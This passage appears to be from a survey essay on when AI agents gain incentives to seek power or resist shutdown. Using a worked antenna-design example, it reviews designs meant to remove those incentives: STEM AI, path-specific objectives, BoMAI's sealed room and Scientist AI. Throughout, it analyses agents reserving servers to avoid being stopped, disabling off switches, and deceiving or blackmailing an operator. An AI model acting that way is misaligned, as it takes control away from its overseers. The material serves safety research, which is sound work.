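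Thorstad raised a related objection in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argued that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, while we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, warning that even careful designers may find it hard to write a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

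The old lady example works because Thorstad has had a lifetime of evidence about robbery. Krakovna and Kramar's result is harder to dismiss this way because training gives no direct evidence about the states whose rewards they shuffle. A shuffled reward function is therefore a more realistic alternative than a Thorstad who enjoys robbery. He can still reply that a capable learner would generalise sensibly from what it has seen, and their proof doesn't rule this out.

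Some incentives to avoid shutdown don't depend on shuffling rewards. If a sales chatbot gets reward for payments and operators sometimes cut conversations short, its actual reward function gives it a reason to avoid being cut off, provided its transition probabilities reflect what the operators do. Shuffling can't give a chess engine that predicts only from the rules a reason to avoid shutdown, because every rearrangement of its rewards is still a set of preferences among board positions, and those positions don't include the state of its power supply.

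## Planning with a model that leaves out the outside world

Other agents' models may leave out less than a chess engine's. For example, an agent might know that people can shut it down but not know how to prevent it. A simple calculation shows which omissions matter.

### A ten-step job

Suppose an agent designs antennas in a physics simulator. Its job has ten steps, and each step of design work earns 1 point. With probability *p*, an operator stops the job after step 3 to free the server for someone else. The agent can prevent this by using step 1 to reserve a second server, but that step earns nothing. These facts describe the agent's real environment, but the agent picks the plan that scores best in its own model.

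If the model has no stop event, the agent predicts 10 points for working straight through and 9 for reserving first, so it doesn't reserve.

If the model also includes the stop and the fact that reserving prevents it, working straight through earns 10 points with probability 1 − *p* and 3 points with probability *p*, an average of 10 − 7*p*. Reserving still earns 9, so the agent reserves when *p* is greater than 1/7, or about 14%.

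Finally, suppose the model contains the stop but not the fact that reserving prevents it. Working straight through is again worth 10 − 7*p*. If the agent reserves first, it expects 9 points from a job that runs to the end and 2 from a job that stops after step 3, for an average of 9 − 7*p*. Reserving always looks one point worse, so the agent won't reserve even if a stop is almost certain.

| What the agent's model contains | Work straight through | Reserve first | Does it reserve? |
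|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 10 | 9 | No |
| The stop, and that reserving prevents it | 10 − 7*p* | 9 | If *p* > 1/7 |
| The stop, but no way to prevent it | 10 − 7*p* | 9 − 7*p* | No |

The true environment is the same in every row. If *p* is 1/2, reserving would raise the expected score in that environment from 6.5 to 9, but only the agent in the middle row has a reason to do it. An agent that plans therefore has an instrumental incentive only if its model contains both a benefit and a way to obtain it.

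Whether an agent reserves also depends on the probability of a stop in its model, not on how often stops actually happen. If it puts the chance at 5%, it won't reserve even if operators stop half of all jobs, while at 50% it will reserve even if they never stop any.

A familiar problem in robotics is a robot that can detect an obstacle but has no information about how to remove it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars could detect the birds but lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Engineers later added that information.

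An agent might also suspect that a solution exists and search for it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies decision makers who explore because they realise there are actions they don't know about. Suppose the antenna agent knows about the stop and can spend step 1 searching for a command that prevents it. If it finds one, it can use it in step 2 (assuming that is early enough) and earn 8 points. If it doesn't, it can expect 9 − 7*p* points. When *p* is 1/2, a failed search leaves it expecting 5.5 points, compared with 6.5 for starting work at once, so searching is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%. Not knowing how to prevent the stop is therefore weaker protection than not knowing about the stop at all, because an agent with no stop in its model wouldn't search for a way to prevent it.

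### Other reasons to want the server

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that work out their best action in a modelled "planning world" and then perform it in the real one. In one design, the stop button works in the real world, but pressing it in the planning world has no effect on what the agent can do. The agent may predict that someone will press the button, but it also predicts that it will carry on working afterwards, so it has no direct incentive to prevent the press.

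Holtman argues that even a very intelligent agent would not get rid of the button to gain more reward. Expecting it to do so confuses the agent in the planning world with the agent in the real world. Only the first maximises the reward, and in its world the button does not reduce that reward. The same applies to the antenna agent whose model has no stop, because better planning would not change its comparison between 10 and 9.

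However, an agent that plans better could find another use for the second server. Suppose the extra computing power raises the value of each later step from 1 point to 1.2, and the agent's model includes this. Reserving the server is then worth 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 points, so the agent reserves it, although its model contains no stop. This prevents the stop, but only as a side effect, since the agent's only incentive is to get the server. Holtman gives a similar example of an agent that has no interest in the signal from a control terminal but might still break up the terminal for spare parts.

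Holtman also describes a less obvious reason an agent might block access to its stop button. A paperclip-making agent might consider threatening people to make them help. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that threats work better once people can't reach the button. The button still has no effect on the agent in the planning world, but people's access to it affects how they respond to threats, and therefore how many paperclips are made. To remove this incentive by omission, designers would have to leave out more than the button's effect on the agent.

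### Ties and side effects

Some actions score the same in an agent's model but have different results outside it. Suppose two antenna designs are each worth 10 points in the model. Testing one of them, but not the other, leaves a process running on a second server, which keeps the job alive when the operator tries to stop it. The agent has no reason to prefer either design, so its choice depends on how its program breaks ties.

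If the program breaks a tie between the designs by tossing a coin, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the one that keeps the job running. That chance would be the same if that design gave the agent a thousand servers or got the job stopped sooner, so there is no systematic pull towards power. The outside results also don't affect the choice when the designs aren't exactly tied. If one design is worth 10.01 in the model and the other 10, the agent picks the first, even if the second would really save it 7 points.

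A pattern can still appear by accident. A program that always picks the first design on its list might happen to pick the one that holds on to servers every time. Side effects can also be regular when something the agent values is correlated with something its model leaves out. If longer simulations produce better antennas, the agent will keep running long simulations and using a lot of electricity. But if a new processor made long simulations use less electricity than short ones, the agent would run the same simulations and use less, because electricity use doesn't affect its choice.

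An agent can still cause harmful side effects because its domain, unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares's isolated regions, shares disks, power lines and roads with the outside world. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute negative side effects to models and objectives that cover only some aspects of the environment an agent acts on. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak pedestrians. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house, and one in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues place a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals at the dangerous end of their scale.

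An agent whose model leaves out people therefore can't scheme against them or take care around them. Teaching the car about pedestrians would help it avoid splashing them, but would also give its planner facts about people. Saisubramanian and colleagues discuss one approach that gives the planner less information about people, in which the agent learns a penalty from human feedback and subtracts it from its score. A penalty of half a point for leaving processes running would break the tie between the antenna designs without giving the agent any information about operators or why they object.

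### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the outcomes an agent plans from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to start it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will. (Ward and colleagues note that some legal definitions also count almost certain side effects as indirectly intended.)

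Their formal definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes *Y* if

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

where *U* is the agent's total utility and E is the expected value in the agent's own causal model. *Y* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the condition. This keeps incidental results out of the set. In the antenna example, suppose *p* is 1/2 and the agent knows that reserving prevents the stop. Reserving is worth 9 and working straight through is worth 6.5. If we fix the outcome that the job continues past step 3, working straight through is worth 10, which is more than 9. So the agent intends to keep the job running.

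The definition applies separately to each way chance events might turn out. If the operator wasn't going to stop the job on a particular day, the agent didn't intentionally cause it to continue that day, because the job would have continued anyway.

All of this depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old example from philosophy in which a man named Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally, because in Louis's model the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people.

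Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. So an agent does not intentionally cause anything it believes it can't influence. They point out that an earlier definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, lacked this property. Suppose an antenna agent knows about the stop but believes nothing can prevent it. The agent can't intend to keep the job running, even if it does much better when the job continues. An agent whose model leaves out the stop can't intend to prevent it either.

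In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a simple way to check for such possibilities using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility. They say an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the decision's influence on that variable, considered separately from the decision's other effects, would change the agent's expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the same test shows where intention is possible.

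For the antenna agent, the path would run from the decision to reserve, through whether the job stops, to the number of points. It exists if the model contains both the stop and the means of preventing it. If we remove the agent's knowledge that reserving prevents the stop, the arrow from the decision to the stop disappears. If we remove the stop itself, there is no variable for the path to pass through. A side effect can instead lack the link to utility. Bob's decision causes Alice's car to burn, but no arrow leads from the car to his utility.

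The path shows that an incentive is possible, but the agent may not act on it. When *p* is 0.1, working straight through is worth 9.3 and reserving is worth 9, so the agent doesn't reserve. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the stop, because preventing the stop without losing points would raise its score to 10. Everitt and colleagues say their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives and require us to know the causal structure. We also need to specify whether a diagram shows the true environment or the agent's model, because a diagram of the true environment contains a path through the stop even when the agent's model does not.

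Outsiders usually can't inspect an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test that involves guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. An antenna agent that reserves servers to avoid being stopped should no longer reserve them once it learns that operators don't stop jobs any more, while an agent that holds on to a server by accident should keep doing so.

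The test can mislead when the observer's causal model differs from the agent's. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the request named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

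### Carlsmith's prerequisites

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith arrives at a similar requirement by asking more broadly when to expect an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he groups the prerequisites under agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the agency condition, the AI must be able to make plans, its behaviour must come from planning, and it must stick to its plans well enough to carry them out. It must also consider a plan that involves going rogue. Carlsmith says this requires a model of the world good enough to recognise routes to power and the benefits of having it. The antenna agent whose model leaves out the stop sees no benefit in power, and the agent that believes nothing can prevent the stop sees no route to preventing it.

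An agent can also miss the plan even when its model contains everything it needs. If the antenna agent has 20 options at each of its ten steps, there are about 10 trillion possible plans, and it may never examine one that starts by reserving a server. Carlsmith worries about relying on this when the agent would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it, because safety then depends on a superintelligent agent continuing to make mistakes. A longer search could find the plan, but if the stop isn't in the model, the agent will still score that plan at 9.

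The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares about the results of its actions, and that it does so over a long enough period for power to be useful. The length of this period matters a lot in the antenna example. If the agent counts only the points from the first five steps, it reserves only when *p* is above 1/2. If it counts only the first four, it never gains by reserving, because it would lose no more points from a stop after step 3 than from the step it gives up to reserve.

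The incentive prerequisite requires going rogue to be the best choice overall, given the chance of failure, any reluctance about the methods and the quality of the best alternative. Suppose reserving servers works only with probability *q*, and the agent dislikes taking them without permission as much as losing *c* points. It should reserve them only when 7*pq* is greater than 1 + *c*. If *p* and *q* are both 1/2, a dislike worth three-quarters of a point is enough to stop it.

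Even an agent that reserves a server is far from taking over the world. Thorstad points out that arguments for AI catastrophe in general need a stronger claim than that agents will pursue some power. They need what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet most of the agency and motivation prerequisites, because people want AI that can run projects and companies. But he thinks AI systems that lack some of these prerequisites, including awareness of their own strategic situation, could probably do a lot of useful intellectual work.

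### Agents that act from habit

Many AI systems don't plan. A *model-free* agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. After training, it looks up an action and performs it without predicting the result.

An agent like this could learn to reserve the second server without representing the stop. Suppose it practises on the real system, where operators stop half the jobs. Jobs earn 9 points when it reserves the server first and average 6.5 when it doesn't, so training can strengthen the habit of reserving. The agent needs only a record that reserving tends to be followed by more points. The requirement that a model contain both a benefit and a means therefore applies to planning but not to habits, which training on real results can strengthen even if the agent doesn't predict those results.

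Whether this happens also depends on the learning algorithm, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They study agents whose supervisors sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with another. The antenna job fits this setup if the operator blocks each of the last seven steps with probability *p*, rather than stopping the job for good, unless the agent has reserved the second server. Working straight through would then still average 10 − 7*p*.

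Q-learning, a common model-free algorithm, estimates the value of an action by adding its reward to the estimated value of the best action available next. This assumes that the agent will be free to take that next action. If the algorithm records a blocked step as the agent doing nothing, it learns that doing nothing earns 0 and working earns 1, and it assumes that the agent will work from then on. Its estimates settle at 10 for working straight through and 9 for reserving, as if the model had no stop, even though the operator's interference occurs throughout the training data.

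Evolution strategies instead try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most total reward. They make no assumption about who chooses the next action, so the blocked steps lower the score of working straight through, and the agent learns to reserve when *p* is above 1/7. Langlois and Everitt found the same contrast in a small grid world with an off switch, where agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone and those trained with evolution strategies learned to disable it.

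Ignoring changes to an agent's later actions, as Q-learning does, isn't always helpful. In another grid world, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it ignored this effect, while the agent trained with evolution strategies avoided it. Q-learning does take into account the points lost to an interruption if it records the stop as something that happens in the environment after the agent's chosen action, rather than as a replacement for that action.

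It is less clear whether a habit can involve intention. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that it can, since people often act intentionally without deliberating. They cite a legal definition on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't explicitly require planning, so a model-free antenna agent might intend to earn points by reserving a server, if its learned values count as beliefs. It is harder to argue that the agent intends to avoid being stopped, because it has no belief about stops.

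The two kinds of agent respond differently when circumstances change. If operators promise to leave all jobs alone, a planner that understands the promise no longer has a reason to reserve, but a model-free agent whose state doesn't include the promise will keep reserving until further training changes the habit.

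## Designs that remove the reason to influence the outside world

A planning agent has an instrumental incentive only if its model contains both a benefit and a way to obtain it, so designers can remove that incentive in several ways. The antenna agent, for example, could reserve a second server so that operators can't end its job. Its designers could try to keep operators and servers out of its model. They could let it know about both but have it score its plans as if reserving a server didn't affect whether the job stops. They could change its situation so that a longer job is actually worth nothing to it. Or they could build a system that predicts what would happen to the job but never chooses a plan. Researchers have proposed designs of all four kinds, which differ greatly in how much they let the system know.

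### Training only on science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system that developers would train only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing, to check that the system isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

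Most importantly, such a system would lack a model of people. Hubinger argues that without detailed knowledge of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick anyone. It could still be very useful for problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology, and he thinks the gains from purely scientific problems could easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI.

Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably wouldn't be safe if it did as well as possible on its training objective. In the limit, he expects the best solvers of scientific problems to have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. He hopes the network will never consider anything outside its sandbox, so that training never produces such a system.

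Hubinger says even that condition isn't quite enough, because a system that thinks only about its sandbox could still create other models that think about things outside it. Suppose someone asks a STEM AI for the best possible learning algorithm. It could treat this as a pure computer science problem, but the algorithm it produces might then learn about people from the data its users supply. He suggests that developers could either try to prevent the network from searching internally for ways to meet a goal, or make sure that any such search is *myopic*, meaning that it aims at a fixed standard for the current output and ignores the output's effects. He expects both to be easier in a system that doesn't model humans, partly because modelling agents may make a system more like an agent.

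The ignorance also makes STEM AI the only one of Hubinger's 11 proposals that can't help with alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), because that work involves thinking about people. He worries that the technology STEM AI produced could make other advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

If STEM AI worked, it would be as well protected as an antenna agent whose model doesn't include being stopped. That protection would last only as long as the AI stayed ignorant of the outside world. If a transparency tool failed to detect that the AI had learned about that world, developers would get no warning.

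### Ignoring one route to the reward

An agent can also know about the outside world but ignore part of it when it scores its actions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this for *delicate* parts of an environment, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One example is the tastes of a content recommender's users. The recommender can get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable, and its designers would find it very hard to specify which tastes users should have.

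Their method has four steps:

1. The designers choose a variable to protect and a default action for the agent.
2. They estimate how the protected variable would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. For each action it considers, the agent calculates the reward it would get if the protected variable developed in that default way, while everything else responded to the action as usual.
4. The agent performs the action with the highest calculated reward in the real environment.

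The score is a *path-specific objective* because it counts only effects that reach the reward through permitted causal paths. In the modified model, no path leads from the action to the protected variable, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Suppose the antenna agent's designers protect the variable "whether the job stops" and make starting work the default. The agent knows that reserving a server would prevent the stop, but it scores both plans as if a stop were equally likely. It therefore gives them the same scores as an agent that believes nothing can prevent the stop, and it never reserves the server. Holtman's agents score plans differently, because they plan as if the stop button had no effect on them. An agent with a path-specific objective still expects to lose points when the job stops, so if some steps were worth more than others, it would have a reason to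 do those first.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. Taking a long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, even after barging. It therefore expects nothing from the short path and takes the long one, earning 1. The designers wanted the agent to take the long path despite the lower reward, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If we subtract 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

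The path-specific agent can still respond to what happens. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. With the person out of the way, it then took the short path on purpose, and its average reward rose to 1.43.

To use this method against power-seeking in general, designers would have to know what to protect. The ice-cream agent has no incentive to move the person, but it would have an incentive to move a dog that nobody had listed. The estimate in the second step can also be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects, so designers need further assumptions, such as those they can build into a simulator. The researchers suggest approximating the estimate by predicting the variable under a trusted policy, using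 a rule for how it normally changes, or freezing it at its current value.

The protected variable can also change as a side effect. In a second experiment, neural networks recommended ten kinds of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. They didn't stop it, because accurate recommendations changed tastes too, and even random ones caused some change. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They add that stability is hard to prove.

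The antenna agent can show the same problem. Suppose the second server makes each later step worth 1.2 points and the chance of a stop is 1/2. With that chance held fixed, reserving the server is worth 6.6 points and working straight through is worth 6.5. The agent reserves the server for its speed, and the job then keeps running when the operator tries to stop it.

### BoMAI's sealed room

Designers can also make outside power actually useless to an agent if they arrange its surroundings carefully enough. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every world a computer program could simulate and tries to maximise its reward. They argue that AIXI would probably work out that its reward depends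 on which key someone presses on a certain computer, and that it would take over the world to control that key if it could find a way.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. By the time its text can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it was trying to get.

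*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work by the same three researchers, sketches a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the apparatus. The researchers say the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. They also consider whether the operator could send a message by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that people block far too few.

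Unlike STEM AI, BoMAI would not be ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists even if it never observed it directly. They add that an operator could give BoMAI data about cancer and ask for research ideas. When BoMAI expects to learn enough from a human mentor, the mentor chooses its actions for an entire episode. The mentor takes over less often as BoMAI learns, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

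### Useless in fact and useless in the model

Cohen and colleagues stress that the room alone doesn't make BoMAI safe. BoMAI plans with a model it learns from experience, so outside power must also be useless "within BoMAI's world-model".

They give an example of how this could fail. The operator types a reward and the computer stores it. One model predicts the number the operator types, and another predicts the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all of BoMAI's experience equally well. Their predictions would differ if the operator, tricked by BoMAI, left the room and then started a process that changed the stored number.

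Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.7 per step, for a total of 7. Suppose the trick uses up two steps, which leaves 5.6 from honest work, and raises the stored total to 10 if it succeeds. Under the typed-reward model, trying the trick yields a total of 5.6, so BoMAI works honestly. Under the stored-reward model, a trick that succeeds with probability *q* yields 5.6 + 4.4*q* on average, so BoMAI should try it whenever *q* is above about 32%. BoMAI's past experience fits both models equally well.

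The antenna agent's model could leave out a path that the true environment contained. Here, the true environment has no path from the outside world back to the episode's rewards, but the agent's model can contain one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that an agent will behave nicely.

When Cohen presented the design online in 2019, in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter asked whether the room has to work or whether the agent only has to believe that it does. The belief would be enough for planning while it lasted. But BoMAI keeps learning, so if outside events did affect its rewards within an episode, evidence of this could change its belief.

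### A penalty for memory

Since experience can't distinguish the two models, Cohen and colleagues rely on BoMAI's *prior*, which is the weight it gives each model before it has any evidence. Each model is a program that predicts BoMAI's observations and rewards. The program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one. Each extra cell multiplies the program's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 1/2, a program that needs 20 more cells gets about a millionth of the weight. (The prior also penalises programs with more internal states.)

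A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode. This doesn't make its predictions worse, because no outside information enters the sealed room, and it can simulate the outside events it skipped once the episode is over. The stored-reward program can't save memory this way. It must output the episode's rewards before the episode ends, so it has to compute in advance what the operator will do after leaving and what will then happen to the computer. It should therefore need more cells and start with less weight. Its weight will stay lower as long as both programs keep making the same correct predictions.

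Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if, roughly, an episode's rewards in the model don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. BoMAI always plans with the model it considers most probable. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that this model is benign in every episode after some point. They call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious".

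The proof combines three claims. After enough experience, the most probable model accurately predicts the results of BoMAI's actions. If β is small enough, that model very probably uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Any model that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Together, these claims imply that the model BoMAI settles on is very probably benign.

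The last of these claims is an assumption, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. The intuition is that keeping track of the room and the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. To show that people could test the assumption, they looked at ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables in the task's state. Tasks with more state variables generally had wider networks. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum with 3 state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two versions of a walking robot with 24.

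This is weak support. The two versions of the walking robot have the same number of variables, yet one network is four times as wide as the other. Several of the agents used model-free algorithms such as DQN, so their networks weren't models of the environment. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and say the next step is to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. The assumption has to hold only in that case, but they found no existing data on it.

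### Objections to BoMAI

No one could run BoMAI as described. The proofs require the true world to be among the models BoMAI considers, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an idealised method for playing games perfectly that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. The comparison is fair, but a practical version would need its own safety argument. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen agreed that each approximation might break the result and that someone would have to check each one.

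More seriously, the theorem covers only what happens after some unknown number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about the earlier episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could easily teach it this. They expect it to take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. If it learns these things in that order, it will be harmless at first because it knows too little to make such plans, and it will stay harmless because by the time it can make them, it will already know that they bring no reward.

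Several people who commented on the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* post were not satisfied with a guarantee of this kind. One pointed out that a false model loses weight whenever BoMAI acts on it and the prediction fails, so BoMAI could act on a false belief about tampering only a limited number of times and would eventually be safe even without a special prior. But one of those attempts might be a disaster. Cohen replied that his proof doesn't depend on such attempts, because it shows that the dangerous models are outweighed without BoMAI ever testing them.

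Wei Dai raised the possibility that a short program might predict BoMAI's observations by simulating a universe whose intelligent inhabitants make the predictions. They could predict accurately for a long time and then stop when it suited them. The comment won the largest of the prizes Cohen had offered. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five, which he considered very high, that such models would at some point dominate the version he had posted. He has since replaced that version's prior with one that includes the memory penalty.

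Other objections concern BoMAI's effect on the operator, who is inside the room, where BoMAI can influence them. Paul Christiano argued that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a human, which are not always good answers. Dai gave an example in which the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the rewards would stop.

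Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator, but they think people could correct this by trial and error because the deception isn't catastrophic. For example, after BoMAI proposes something, a team could start a new episode and ask it for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Dai doubted this would be practical, since BoMAI would also design that argument, and the reply to it, to sound good.

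Cohen also worried that, as a side effect of seeking high rewards, BoMAI might persuade the operator of a false but compelling view of the world, which the operator might spread after leaving. BoMAI's reward would not depend on whether this happened. Cohen argued that surprising outcomes are likely only when something optimises for them, so an accidental catastrophe would be improbable. Farquhar and colleagues make the same kind of assumption when they require a protected variable to be stable. It is hard to be confident in this assumption for an agent much more persuasive than any human.

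Cohen and colleagues worry most about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They argue that the threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This is a good reason for the operator not to give in, but he would have to remember it while a very capable agent was trying to frighten him.

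### Predicting instead of acting

STEM AI could turn out to be an agent, and the ice-cream agent and BoMAI are agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) mention narrow knowledge and short planning horizons as ways to make agents less dangerous, but they would prefer to build a non-agent. They propose Scientist AI, which has a world model that produces theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would know a great deal about the world, including how people and dangerous AI agents behave, but it would have no goals to act on.

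If someone described the antenna job to such a system, it could report that reserving a server raises the expected score when a stop is likely enough. Like a power-seeking planner, it would represent the benefit and how to get it, but it would not reserve the server. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system for scientific research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

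A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world through them. If an election is so close that a confident forecast for either candidate would make that candidate win, either forecast would turn out to be correct, and a system trained to make correct forecasts could in effect choose the winner. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect on anything, so that the right answer doesn't depend on what the system says.

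In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this into a formal argument about the part of the system that makes predictions, the Predictor. They are concerned that ordinary language models pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by learning to continue human text. The Predictor's training data would therefore separate facts from claims. If someone wrote "I must not be switched off", the data would record that a person wrote this at a certain time and place, and the Predictor would have to explain why they wrote it instead of learning to write similar things.

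The Predictor's training must also be *consequence-invariant*. The training signal may depend on a fixed set of data and on the Predictor's prior, but never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards the system for causing particular events in the world. It also means that training can't favour a forecast for helping to cause the outcome it predicted.

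Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the probability of harm is 1% when the system stays silent and 3% when it answers, the difference in log-odds is about 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

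The guardrail depends on the Predictor, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor systematically underestimated harm. The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible Predictors do that, and consequence-invariant training does not directly reward it.

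Suppose a disaster requires wrong answers to 40 particular questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are wrong is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together, so the argument depends on whether training introduces such a cause. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for consequences would introduce one, and their design excludes such rewards. They also require that nobody has selected the data adversarially.

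The result holds only under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people's misuse of accurate predictions. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what separating facts from claims must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

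It may also be hard to keep planning out of a system that can answer questions about planning. Hubinger raised this problem about microscope AI, another of his 11 proposals, in which people study what a predictive model has learned but never let it act. He argues that a model probably has to run some kind of search for good actions to answer a question such as "what is the best action for this agent to take?" Bengio and colleagues would reply that a search to answer a question is different from a search for the answer with the best effects on the world, and that only training on consequences favours the second kind.

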